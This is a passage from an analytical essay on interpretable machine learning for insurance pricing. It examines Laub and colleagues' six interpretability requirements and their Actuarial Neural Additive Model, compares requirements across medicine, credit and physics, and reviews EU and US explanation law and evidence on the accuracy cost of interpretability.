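| Monotonicity | Capture known one-way relationships | Outputs | Yes |
| Smoothness | Avoid abrupt changes as certain inputs vary | Outputs | Yes |

Laub and colleagues argue that generalized linear and additive models inherently have the first three properties, and that people call neural networks black boxes because they lack these properties. This is too strong for variable importance, since permutation importance works on any model and can rank a neural network's variables too. The ranking in an additive model is more direct. Laub and colleagues measure how much each curve or surface varies across the policies, so an almost flat curve ranks low.

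Sparsity can describe a model's outputs, as when a network ignores an input, so that changing it never changes the prediction. It can also describe how a model is built, as when an additive model has five surfaces rather than 36. Sparsity is required because even a linear model or a decision tree may stop being interpretable when it has too many inputs.

Monotonicity and smoothness are the properties labeled "practical". Insurers expect the premium to usually rise as a driver's bonus-malus score worsens, and an actuary would struggle to defend a model that lowered it. Actuaries have long used smoothing, for instance in tables of death rates by age. If predicted claims jump up and down between ages 41, 42 and 43, the insurer probably has too few drivers of each age to give a reliable figure.

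Laub and colleagues do not keep strictly to this label. They introduce the two conditions as something a pricing model needs in addition to interpretability, but later write that enforcing monotonicity can improve interpretability. A jagged model could be interpretable but unfit for use if the conditions are purely practical, but it is not interpretable if they are part of interpretability.

The listed requirements on a model's form let people see what it does, while those on its outputs, such as monotonicity and smoothness, make people more likely to approve of what they see. An engineer can build a neural network whose predictions never fall as the bonus-malus score worsens, but that doesn't make the network any easier to understand. An additive model whose bonus-malus curve dips between 120 and 130 is still readable, which is why an actuary can spot the dip.

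The line between outputs and form is not perfectly sharp, because even an interaction can be detected from the outputs. In the invented pricing example, the young driver with a poor record had a prediction of −1.80 on the log scale, and a 45-year-old with the same record had −1.95. If a young driver with an average record gets −2.10 and a 45-year-old with an average record gets −2.30, then being young adds 0.15 when the record is poor and 0.20 when it is average. The difference, −0.05, is the interaction, and an analyst could have found it by running a black box four times. But with nine inputs, the analyst would have to repeat the comparison for every pair of inputs and at many settings of the other seven. The additive form guarantees that those settings do not affect the comparison on the log scale.

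The list of conditions lacks a convention, such as centering, that fixes the separate contributions in an additive model. Laub and colleagues impose one but write that it "is not directly related to interpretability," which is hard to reconcile with their own requirement of an exact description of each main effect. Without a convention, age could contribute either 0.20 or 0.30 with no change in the predictions, and an actuary would not know what the age curve means.

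### How the requirements differ between domains

Consumer credit resembles insurance because most inputs have plain meanings and both industries answer to regulators. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) give banks a checklist that overlaps heavily with the insurance list. Both include additivity, sparsity, smoothness and monotonicity, and the bank checklist adds linearity and whether people can plot the effects. Sudjianto and Zhang prefer effects of one or two inputs because people can view them as a curve or a surface, while a function of five inputs is hard to picture.

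Sudjianto and Zhang, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, count monotonicity and smoothness as interpretability constraints, not as a separate group of practical ones. They also require the effects in a credit model to match what the business expects, such as a lower credit score raising the predicted chance of default. They treat this as part of showing that a model is conceptually sound, which US bank supervisors expected of banks in 2021.

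Laub and colleagues' verdicts are all or nothing, whereas Sudjianto and Zhang award each model up to four stars for how well people can understand a single prediction and up to four for the whole model. A decision tree gets four stars for single predictions and two and a half for the whole, as does a kind of sparse neural network that divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula in each. A customer who asks about one refusal and a supervisor who wants to check the entire model would reasonably give these models different marks. However, Sudjianto and Zhang based the ratings on their own expert judgment and did not test them on readers.

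In medicine, people may have to use a model without a computer. For such settings, Rudin and colleagues recommend scoring systems, which are small enough to memorize. A well-known example is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A doctor adds one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke, giving a total from 0 to 6.

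CHADS₂ would fail the insurance list if smoothness applied to age, because a patient's score rises by a full point at 75 and doesn't otherwise change with age. A smooth age curve would describe the risk more accurately, but a doctor couldn't add it up at the bedside. The most important requirement here is that a person can do the arithmetic, which smoothness would make harder.

Sparsity is also useful when the inputs may be wrong. Rudin and colleagues report that COMPAS, a tool US courts use in bail and parole decisions, could require more than 130 variables, and that typing errors in them have influenced its results. A decision tree with a couple of variables appears to be about as accurate, and a defendant could check its inputs much more easily.

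Natural images need different requirements. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a network should compare a picture with earlier cases, or keep different concepts in separate parts of its calculation, so that people can look at the intermediate steps. Using fewer pixels would not make the model easier to understand, and monotonicity does not suit images, because brightening a given pixel should not always raise the predicted probability that the picture shows a cat.

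In physics, the requirements often come from laws of nature. Gambhir and colleagues describe models of galaxies built to give the same answer when a photograph is rotated, since rotation doesn't change what kind of galaxy it shows. Other models obey the symmetries of relativity or learn to satisfy a known differential equation. These conditions rule out predictions that contradict physics, but most such models still rely on large neural networks, so Gambhir and colleagues regard them as less interpretable than simple formulas.

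These differences support Rudin and colleagues' doubts about a universal list. Even sparsity, the most widely shared requirement, does not apply to images. The differences also show that "domain" is a rough guide, because a hospital might use a six-point score at the bedside and an image classifier in the radiology department. The requirements depend on the type of data, who reads the model and the circumstances in which they read it. People also want explanations for different reasons. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) includes the examples of a medical researcher who wants to learn what causes a disease and someone defending an automated decision in court, who needs the reasons for that one prediction.

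### Experts, customers and the law

Experts usually write the requirements. Rudin and colleagues note that it may be unclear at first which definition of interpretability to use, and that it may need refining, sometimes over several rounds with those experts. Laub and colleagues drew up the insurance list themselves from older pricing models and research on interpretability. They do not report asking customers or regulators what those groups need to understand. An expert's list can easily miss those needs, since a customer may care much less about a smooth age curve than about which fact raised the premium and how to correct it.

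The law gives customers some of what the list leaves out. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

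Like the insurance definition, this standard concerns cause and effect in the model, but it does not require the model to be readable. A company can find out exactly what a neural network would have predicted for a slightly different customer by running it again with the changed details. Additive models do not automatically pass under the ruling, since an unexplained formula would fail however simple its structure looks to an actuary.

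The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it properly. EU lawmakers have postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Companies therefore have little official detail on what "transparent enough" means.

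Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them and involve certain high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. However, the delay described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also covers the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, adds that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle the person to an explanation.

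Motor insurance falls outside these articles because, within insurance, the act's high-risk list covers only the pricing of life and health policies. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, addressed the other uses of AI in insurance in an August 2025 opinion. It expects insurers to be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to the person receiving it. This comes closer than the insurance definition to specifying who must understand a model.

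US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender using a scoring system may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of other applicants. This is simple in an additive model, because each factor contributes separately to the score. If the factors interact, the lender must first choose a method for dividing the score among them, and different methods can produce different reasons.

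These European and American rules require somebody to give a correct and understandable explanation, but none of them prescribes a model's form. The company can decide whether it needs an inherently interpretable model to give that explanation. Satisfying the six insurance requirements would make explanation easier, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the law.

### A list copied from familiar models

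Laub and colleagues say they arrived at their requirements partly by inspecting classical pricing models, "which are widely considered interpretable." The definition could therefore be criticized as circular. If the requirements describe generalized additive models, a neural network built as an additive model is bound to do well on them, and the result might show only that the new model resembles the old ones.

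A definition has to start from some agreed cases, though. One that called a linear formula with two inputs uninterpretable would plainly miss what people mean by the word. The danger is a list of requirements that can never reject the types of model it was based on, but this list can. A generalized linear model with hundreds of inputs fails on sparsity, and an additive model with a dip in its bonus-malus curve fails on monotonicity, although actuaries have long regarded both types of model as interpretable.

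The list has substance, but the way it was drawn up depends on an unproven assumption that actuaries understand the classical models because of the listed features. Actuaries may find generalized linear models, introduced in 1972, easy partly because they have studied them throughout their careers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how well people understand models with and without a given feature, preferably using people who had never seen either kind.

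### Meeting the requirements without being understandable

Rudin and colleagues warn that solving their optimization problem may still not make a model interpretable enough to use in practice. In the additive model with nine inputs and 36 surfaces, for example, the effect of age on a particular driver's prediction is hard to work out, even if every curve and surface is exact, smooth, and easy to plot and understand. Age appears in one curve and eight surfaces, so an actuary who wants to know what would happen if the driver were ten years older must read nine values for the current age and nine for the new one, then add up the differences.

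Sparsity is supposed to prevent this, but the list has no limit on the number of terms, so prevention depends on a modeler noticing the problem.

The warning does little to weaken Rudin and colleagues' position, because they treat the constraints as an aid to searching. Well-designed constraints help a modeler find promising candidates. People can then examine those candidates, revise the constraints and try again. Rudin and colleagues would even accept a model that scored slightly worse on the formula if it were more useful.

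Laub and colleagues cannot give quite the same reply, because they conclude that a model is interpretable once it satisfies every requirement on the list. But their definition also says the requirements are meant to make the model easy to understand, and this could be read as a separate condition. On that reading, a model that meets all six requirements and still confuses actuaries is not interpretable, and the list needs correcting. Nobody could then settle whether a model is interpretable without watching people use it. This reading seems better, since otherwise a careless list could make any model interpretable.

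### Agreement with what experts believe

Some of the insurance requirements may concern whether experts agree with a model more than whether they understand it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish understanding from agreement in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They call it more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, an idea they take from Martens and Baesens (2010).

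Their example is a model that predicts that the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. It is highly comprehensible, because anyone can apply it without error, but not at all justifiable, because nobody who understands weather would believe it.

Monotonicity in the bonus-malus score is a typical justifiability constraint, because actuaries impose it based on what they already know. Smoothness is partly one too. Including such constraints in a definition of interpretability is a problem because they can hide patterns in the data. New French drivers start with a score of 100, so the people at 100 include both beginners and experienced drivers whose past claims brought them there. If beginners have more accidents, real claims might peak at 100 and fall slightly just above it. A monotone curve would flatten that peak, so the actuary would be more comfortable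 with the model but know less about the insurer's customers.

One reply is that experts will not use a model they find unreasonable. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts found rules more acceptable when they respected monotonicity constraints. This is a good reason to impose the constraints, but experts can accept a model without understanding it. The other, more relevant reply is that monotonicity makes a curve easier to use whether or not anyone believes in it. A person who knows that the bonus-malus curve never falls also knows that, of any two otherwise identical drivers, the one with the worse record will not get the lower prediction. If the curve has dips, the person must remember where they are. A monotone model that also runs in the expected direction is even easier to use, because people's first guess about it will be right.

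Justifiability can improve comprehensibility as Fürnkranz and colleagues measure it, since people probably make fewer mistakes with a model that behaves as they expect. They also think justifiability depends on comprehensibility, because a person has to understand a model before checking it against what they know. In the insurance list, the requirements on form have to make the model understandable before anyone can check it this way.

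Fürnkranz and colleagues also question the link between sparsity and what people accept. In a crowdsourcing study with 390 participants and nearly 3,000 judgments, they compared shorter and longer rules in four domains. They found no sign that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the domains people preferred longer ones. The study measured how plausible people found a rule, not whether they could apply it, so sparsity may still help understanding. But the results suggest that an insurer can't expect the list with the fewest terms to be both easy to follow and plausible, because some readers may find it too simple to be right.

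It would be clearer to assess a model's readability apart from its agreement with experts' expectations. An insurer could report separately that its model is readable and that it agrees with what actuaries expect. A readable model might disagree with actuaries, for example about beginners at a score of 100, and that disagreement is often what they most need to see.

### A definition without domain knowledge

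Gambhir and colleagues make this separation by using "interpretability" only for a model's structure and "explainability" for the further step of connecting that structure to existing knowledge. Their example is Newton's law of gravitation, which contains a constant for the strength of gravity. If the constant had a different value, the law would describe a different universe and contradict measurements, but people would understand the formula just as well.

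This definition divides the six insurance requirements in roughly the same way as the distinction between form and outputs. Transparent main effects and interactions concern a model's structure, so they belong to interpretability. The requirement that a worse record raise predicted claims reflects insurance knowledge, so it belongs to explainability. Monotonicity falls between the two, because it requires the curve to move in only one direction, which concerns structure, and that direction to be upward, which concerns drivers. Gambhir and colleagues would accept that an additive model with a downward bonus-malus curve is fully interpretable, but would add that nobody can yet explain it.

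Gambhir and colleagues do disagree with Laub and colleagues, but less than it first appears, because "domain-specific requirements" can mean two things. It can mean that the model must agree with what the domain's experts believe, or that the requirements should suit the domain's data and readers. Gambhir and colleagues reject only the first as a condition of interpretability. They describe interpretability as subjective and say that the designer or user of a model decides what they can interpret. This allows actuaries to ask for curves and doctors to ask for scores they can memorize.

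They also don't manage to keep domain knowledge out completely. They write that people approximate what a model does partly by giving meaning to its components, as when a physicist thinks of Newton's constant as the strength of gravity. An actuary does the same when reading "bonus-malus score" on the axis of a plot. If the label were "input 7," the curve would have the same shape, but the actuary could not say how the model's prediction changes for a driver who has just made a claim.

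## A neural network built to meet an insurer's requirements

Laub and colleagues built the Actuarial Neural Additive Model to satisfy their six requirements. They started from the neural additive model, whose form already makes main effects visible. They added interactions between pairs of inputs, along with ways to enforce monotonicity, smoothness and sparsity.

### One network for each input

A neural additive model is an additive model in which a separate small network produces each input's curve. To train the networks together, a computer repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights in every network to reduce it. One of the two network designs that Agarwal and colleagues tried has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters per input. Nobody has to read those parameters, because a function of one input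 is easy to tabulate. If ages are whole numbers, an analyst can run the age network once for each age from 18 to 100, store the 83 results and discard the network without changing any prediction.

The other design has a single layer of 1,024 units of a new kind, which Agarwal and colleagues call ExU. An ordinary unit multiplies its input by a weight w, while an ExU unit multiplies it by eʷ. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55, so modest weights can produce a very steep curve. They tested the units on 100 evenly spaced points, each with its own random probability, so the correct curve zigzags. An ordinary network with 1,024 units learned a fairly smooth curve, while the ExU network followed the jumps.

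Agarwal and colleagues wanted their model to learn jumps because some jumps are real. In records of intensive-care patients, for example, they attribute jumps in the curve for bilirubin, a substance doctors measure in the blood, to genuine patterns. But ExU units, which produced jumpier curves, predicted deaths in those records about as well as ordinary units did. Accuracy alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the jumpier curves, which suits insurers because they usually want smooth ones.

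### The insurer's version

The Actuarial Neural Additive Model has one subnetwork for each input it keeps and one for each pair of inputs it keeps. For claim counts, Laub and colleagues use this formula:

log(μ) = β + Σ αᵢ sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ αⱼₖ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + log(exposure)

Here μ is the expected number of claims, β is a constant, sᵢ is the curve for one input, hⱼₖ is the surface for a pair of inputs, and each α is a weight that scales a curve or surface. Exposure is the fraction of a year that the policy covers. A six-month policy contributes log(0.5), which halves the expected number of claims. The model receives a categorical input, such as fuel type, as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the right category.

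Each term in the model uses at most two variables, so an actuary can plot it, however complicated the subnetwork that produces it. When choosing pairs, Laub and colleagues used subnetworks with ten hidden layers, which shrink steadily from 100 units toward the output. If each layer has ten units fewer than the one before, a single subnetwork has about 34,000 parameters, but an actuary can use one heatmap in place of them.

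Splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, could also supply the curves and surfaces. Laub and colleagues prefer neural networks partly because a subnetwork can take text or an image as its input and handle categories with thousands of values, such as postal codes. It can also share what it learns between predictions of how often drivers claim and how much their claims cost. Their experiments use none of these abilities. They used ordinary tables of data and dropped the postal code because latitude and longitude already gave the location.

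### Monotonicity

An ordinary subnetwork could learn a curve that falls in places as the bonus-malus level rises. Where the prediction must only rise or only fall as an input increases, Laub and colleagues replace the subnetwork with lattice regression, which stores the function's values at points on a grid and interpolates between them.

With one input, the lattice is a curve made of straight segments. The Belgian bonus-malus scale in the data runs from 0 to 22, with higher levels for worse records. On a lattice with ten grid points, numbered 0 to 9, the model rescales a driver's level to 9 × level / 22. Level 11 becomes 4.5, so the curve's value there is the average of its values at points 4 and 5.

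With two inputs, the grid is a rectangle, and the model blends the values at the four corners around a driver's position:

m = (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)λ₀₀ + γ₁(1 − γ₂)λ₁₀ + (1 − γ₁)γ₂λ₀₁ + γ₁γ₂λ₁₁

The four λs are the corner values, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how far across the cell the driver lies in each direction, from 0 to 1. The surface rises with the first input if each grid value is at least as large as its neighbor one step lower on that input, because the values between the corners then follow the same order. A grid with eight points in each direction has 64 values and needs 56 of these comparisons.

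A training step can break the order. Suppose an update leaves a curve's three grid values at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. Because the third value is lower than the second, the program replaces the three with the closest set that never falls, measuring closeness by the sum of the squared changes. Lowering 0.4 to 0.3 gives a sum of 0.1², or 0.01. Moving both values to their average of 0.35 gives 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005, and no other permitted set is closer. Training then continues from 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35.

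Repairing one pair can put another out of order. Starting from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, averaging the first two values gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. Averaging the last two then gives 0.25, 0.175 and 0.175, and the first pair is out of order again. Dykstra's projection algorithm therefore goes through the constraints repeatedly. Before it repairs a pair again, it undoes that pair's correction from the previous round, so that the values approach the permitted set closest to the original. In this example, the second round gives 0.2125, 0.19375 and 0.19375, and later rounds approach 0.2 for all three.

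Laub and colleagues run ten rounds after each update, the default in their software. In the example, ten rounds would leave the first value above the second by less than a millionth. Longer grids can need more rounds, so anyone who rebuilds the model should check the final grid, which takes nine comparisons for a ten-point curve. They should also keep the weight α on a monotone curve positive, because the training constraints apply only to the grid values and a negative weight would turn a rising curve into a falling one.

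The main alternative to these hard constraints is a penalty. In *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, Richman and Wüthrich (2024) keep an ordinary network that combines all its inputs. For each policy, they create artificial copies that differ in a single input, such as the bonus-malus score, and add to the loss whenever the predictions move in the wrong direction as that input changes. Laub and colleagues object that a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. A lattice is also easier to read than Richman and Wüthrich's network, because its parameters are points on the curve.

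### Smoothness

Richman and Wüthrich give a commercial reason for smooth prices. Customers expect their premiums to change gradually with age, and an insurer whose rates rise one year and fall the next has to spend money answering complaints. For smoothness, Laub and colleagues do use a penalty:

smoothness penalty = ω × Σ |s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| / h²

The x values are evenly spaced points along the input's range (1,000 in the experiments), and h is the distance between neighbors. The expression inside the bars is a second difference, which measures how sharply the curve bends. If the age curve has values of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.11 at ages 41, 42 and 43, the second difference is 0.11 − 0.32 + 0.10, or −0.11. If the middle value were 0.105, the three points would lie on a straight line and the penalty would be zero. The curve can therefore be as steep as needed to fit the data, as long as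 it bends little. The weight ω sets the tradeoff between accuracy and straighter curves.

The penalty applies only to curves, although the requirement concerns predictions. Policyholder age, for example, also affects the prediction through any surface that includes it. Even if the age curve is smooth, a rough surface can make a driver's premium noticeably higher at 42 than at 41 or 43.

### Choosing the terms

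With 11 inputs there are 55 possible pairs, and a model that kept them all would be slow to train and tedious to read. Laub and colleagues choose terms in three stages:

1. **Main effects.** They train ten models with a curve for every input and no surfaces, each from a different random start, because neural networks can give different results when training starts from different weights. They rank the inputs by the variance of their curves, averaged over the ten models, and drop those whose curves are almost flat.
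2. **Interactions.** They consider a pair only if both of its inputs survived. They add each candidate surface in turn to the model of main effects, retrain that surface and its two curves with everything else frozen, and record how far the loss falls on policies set aside for validation. The pairs that reduce it most go into the model.
3. **Final training.** They train all the chosen curves and surfaces together, and only now include the penalties.

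Examining a pair of inputs only if the procedure has kept both saves computation, but it can miss an interaction. For example, diesel cars might have more accidents than gasoline cars in the west of a country and fewer, by the same amount, in the east. The fuel curve would be flat when averaged over the country, so the procedure would drop fuel before examining it together with longitude.

### Putting the objective together

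The last penalty keeps each curve separate from the surfaces that share its input, since the data alone do not determine how to divide an effect between a main effect and an interaction. For each such pair, Laub and colleagues multiply the curve's value by the surface's value for each policy and average the products over the training data. This average is the covariance, because both are already centered at zero. The penalty is proportional to the covariance's absolute value, so it is zero when the two are uncorrelated. The printed formula pairs each surface with only one of its two curves, but the condition it is meant to enforce covers both, so a faithful rebuild should include both.

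Training then minimizes

−Σ log φ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + smoothness penalty + separation penalty

subject to the ordering constraints on the lattices. The term φ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the outcome that actually occurred for policy i, or the probability density when the outcome is an amount of money. The printed equation omits the minus sign. Anyone who copied it literally would be searching for the model that fits the data worst, but the surrounding text makes clear that Laub and colleagues mean the negative log-likelihood.

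For claim counts they use the Poisson distribution, which makes the first term equivalent to the Poisson deviance.

Training does not determine eight of the model's settings: the number of layers and the width of the subnetworks for curves, the same two settings for surfaces, two settings for the resolution of the lattices, and the weights of the two penalties. Laub and colleagues train the model with many combinations of these settings and keep the one with the lowest loss on the validation data.

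### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true curves for real drivers, so Laub and colleagues began with artificial data whose curves they had chosen themselves. They generated two sets of 50,000 observations, one with little noise and one with a lot. Each observation has ten inputs, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and an outcome that behaves like the cost of a claim. Two inputs each affect the outcome through their own curve, six affect it in pairs through three surfaces, and the last two have no effect.

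The selection procedure was good at removing irrelevant inputs. At both noise levels, the curves for the two useless inputs were almost flat, and the three true pairs reduced the validation loss the most. In the noisy data, however, the plot of candidate pairs also made a false pair look worth including. Laub and colleagues left it out because its two inputs already appeared in other surfaces. But they already knew which pairs were true, and an actuary looking at a similar plot for real drivers would not know this.

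The fitted curves had the right general shapes. With little noise, the smoothness penalty flattened some real turning points. With a lot of noise, the penalty was too weak, and the curves were more jagged than the true ones.

Laub and colleagues compared their model with six others. Gradient boosting, a black box, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The explainable boosting machine uses similar trees but keeps them in an additive model. LocalGLMnet is a neural network with the form of a linear model, except that its coefficients can differ from driver to driver. The table also includes results for the Belgian motor policies. Lower numbers are better in every column.

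| Model | Low noise: loss | Low noise: mean absolute error | High noise: loss | High noise: mean absolute error | Belgian policies: loss × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | **1.65** | 699 | **4.25** | 1,167 | **37.88** |
| Additive model with splines | 1.69 | 721 | 4.28 | 1,130 | 38.40 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.72 | **665** | 4.57 | **1,045** | 37.98 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1.80 | 780 | 4.45 | 1,256 | 38.01 |
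| LocalGLMnet | 2.10 | 967 | 4.72 | 1,466 | 37.97 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.16 | 920 | 4.86 | 1,466 | 37.95 |
| Generalized linear model | 2.64 | 1,097 | 5.17 | 1,380 | 38.03 |

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood on data the models did not see in training. A difference of 0.04, such as the gap between the new model and the spline model at low noise, means the new model typically gave about 4% more probability density to what happened.

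Gradient boosting had the lowest mean absolute error at both noise levels, about 5% and 10% below the new model's. This difference matters less for pricing because a model minimizes mean absolute error by predicting the median outcome, but an insurer has to charge for the average, which is higher when a few claims are very large.

The test favored additive models in two ways. The true relationship was a sum of curves and surfaces, which is the form such models assume. The new model and the spline model also received only the inputs and pairs that survived selection, while the ordinary network received all ten inputs. Laub and colleagues suggest that the network may have fitted noise for this reason. Its poor result shows that an unrestricted model can do badly on data whose structure it can represent. The test did not measure how well the network would have done with the same inputs as the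 other two models. Laub and colleagues also removed observations with extreme outcomes before setting aside the test set (0.8% of the low-noise data and 4% of the high-noise data), so no model had to predict the largest claims.

### Belgian motor policies

The real data cover 163,212 motor policies from an unnamed Belgian insurer. The task was to predict how many claims each policy would produce. Of the 11 inputs, Laub and colleagues dropped coverage level, sex, private or work use, and whether the car belonged to a fleet, because their curves were almost flat. They kept bonus-malus level, policyholder age, vehicle age, engine power, fuel type, latitude and longitude. From the 21 possible pairs they chose five:

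- latitude and longitude;
- longitude and vehicle age;
- longitude and engine power;
- fuel type and vehicle age;
- policyholder age and vehicle age.

The finished model therefore consists of 12 plots. The bonus-malus level appears in a single rising curve and in none of the surfaces, so a worse record never lowers anyone's prediction. Moving from one level to another also multiplies predicted claims by the same factor for every driver. To see how the prediction changes as a policyholder gets older, an actuary has to read one curve and one surface, far fewer plots than in a model with a surface for every pair of variables. Vehicle age is harder to interpret because it appears in three surfaces.

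Some surfaces are easier to read than to explain. The surface for latitude and longitude is a map, on which an actuary can look for cities. The surface for longitude and engine power is just as exact, but it is not obvious why a powerful engine would add a different amount of risk in the east of Belgium than in the west.

The new model had the lowest loss, but the differences were tiny. Its loss was 0.0007 per policy lower than the ordinary neural network's, so it typically assigned about 0.07% more probability to the observed number of claims. Its lead over the linear model was about twice as large. Laub and colleagues report one figure per model, from a single division of the data, without error bars. The test set had about 32,600 policies, and most policies produce no claims in a given year, so a different division might well change the order of the leading models. The results support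 the claim that the additive model predicts about as well as the black boxes on these data, but they are weak evidence that it predicts better.

The spline model came last, behind even the linear model. This is odd, because an additive model can reproduce a linear one with the same inputs by making every curve straight. The spline model's selection process may have removed a useful term, or its curves may have fitted noise. Either way, the gap of 0.52 hundredths between the two additive models probably reflects how they were fitted more than any general advantage of neural networks over splines.

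### Choices left to the modeler

Two teams using this method could build different models, because each must judge how many curves and surfaces to include. Laub and colleagues chose the five Belgian pairs partly because they had the largest effects on the loss and together included every input found in the top ten candidate pairs. Another team could reasonably have used three pairs or eight. The modeler also decides which inputs need monotone or smooth curves.

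The weight on smoothness and the other settings were chosen for the lowest validation loss among 150 combinations tried on the Belgian data, not by asking what actuaries find readable. The resulting curves are as smooth as is useful for prediction, which may be more or less smooth than an actuary wants.

Unlike the plots for the original neural additive model, the final plots also don't show how uncertain the curves are. Agarwal and colleagues train several models and draw all their curves on one chart, over shading that shows where data are plentiful. Readers can see that the estimates are uncertain where the curves spread apart. Laub and colleagues train ten models to select inputs but interpret a single final model, so an actuary cannot tell from its plots which bends would reappear if the model were retrained.

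Laub and colleagues did not ask anyone, such as actuaries, customers or regulators, to predict the model's output, find a fault in it or explain a premium from the plots. They based their conclusion that the model is interpretable on its form and their own reading of the 12 plots.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin disputes the common assumption that an interpretable model must predict less well than a black box. As Laub and colleagues summarize the argument, interpretable models can match black boxes when the data are well prepared and the inputs are meaningful. People can also see what is wrong with an interpretable model and fix it, which may make it more accurate.

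In one sense a trade-off is unavoidable. A sufficiently large neural network can represent any additive model and many other functions, so with unlimited data and perfect training it could never do worse than an additive model. Rudin's claim is about real datasets, which are limited and noisy. On these, extra flexibility lets a model learn chance patterns in the training data as well as real ones, and the harm can outweigh the benefit.

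How much accuracy these restrictions lose depends heavily on interactions between inputs. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, neural additive models with no surfaces were close to unrestricted networks in predicting deaths in intensive care (0.830 against 0.832, where 1 is perfect) and slightly ahead in detecting credit card fraud. For California house prices, however, their error was 14% higher than that of unrestricted networks. Location probably explains much of this gap. The longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but separate curves for longitude and latitude cannot single out a city, because each curve adds the same amount to the prediction everywhere along a line on the map.

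Adding surfaces recovers much of the loss. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared additive models with and without pairs on six datasets. The table gives the errors for two of them, house prices and bicycle rentals, each on its own scale.

| Model | California house prices | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.728 | 141.9 |
| Explainable boosting machine, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 |
| Explainable boosting machine, curves and surfaces | 0.462 | 49.4 |

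Surfaces halved the error for bicycle rentals, presumably because the time of day affects rentals differently on workdays and weekends. On Koike's other datasets the improvement was small, and for predicting survival on the *Titanic* it was well within the variation between test runs.

Broader comparisons also find that interpretable models lose little accuracy on tabular data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that additive models performed about as well as two black-box methods on ten datasets from fields such as healthcare and finance. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven additive models against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 training runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for such data, which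 means a black box can still be more accurate on individual datasets.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model across 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though their advantage had narrowed over time.

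Most of the comparisons that Doohan and colleagues found were small. The median dataset had 1,400 observations and seven inputs. Of the datasets for which researchers reported network depth, 70% involved a single hidden layer. The review is therefore good evidence about small networks on modest tables but weak evidence about large ones. The Belgian data have a typical number of inputs but more than 100 times as many observations as the median dataset, a combination that tends to favor neural networks. This makes the ordinary network's small gain over the linear model there all the more notable.

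A neural network may also be the wrong model to compare with an additive one. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), gradient-boosted trees generally predict better than deep neural networks on tabular data, and additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate. An insurer that wants to know how much accuracy it gives up for interpretability should compare its additive model with the best black box of any type that it can train. On the Belgian data, gradient boosting did slightly worse than the ordinary network, so the choice of comparison model made no difference there.

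Choosing among interpretable models can matter more than choosing between an interpretable model and a black box. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, clearly outperformed linear models. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods performed about equally and no stable ranking emerged. Methods that search explicitly for small models took much longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so its results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. But they suggest that someone who tries only a linear model could blame interpretability for errors that a better interpretable model would avoid.

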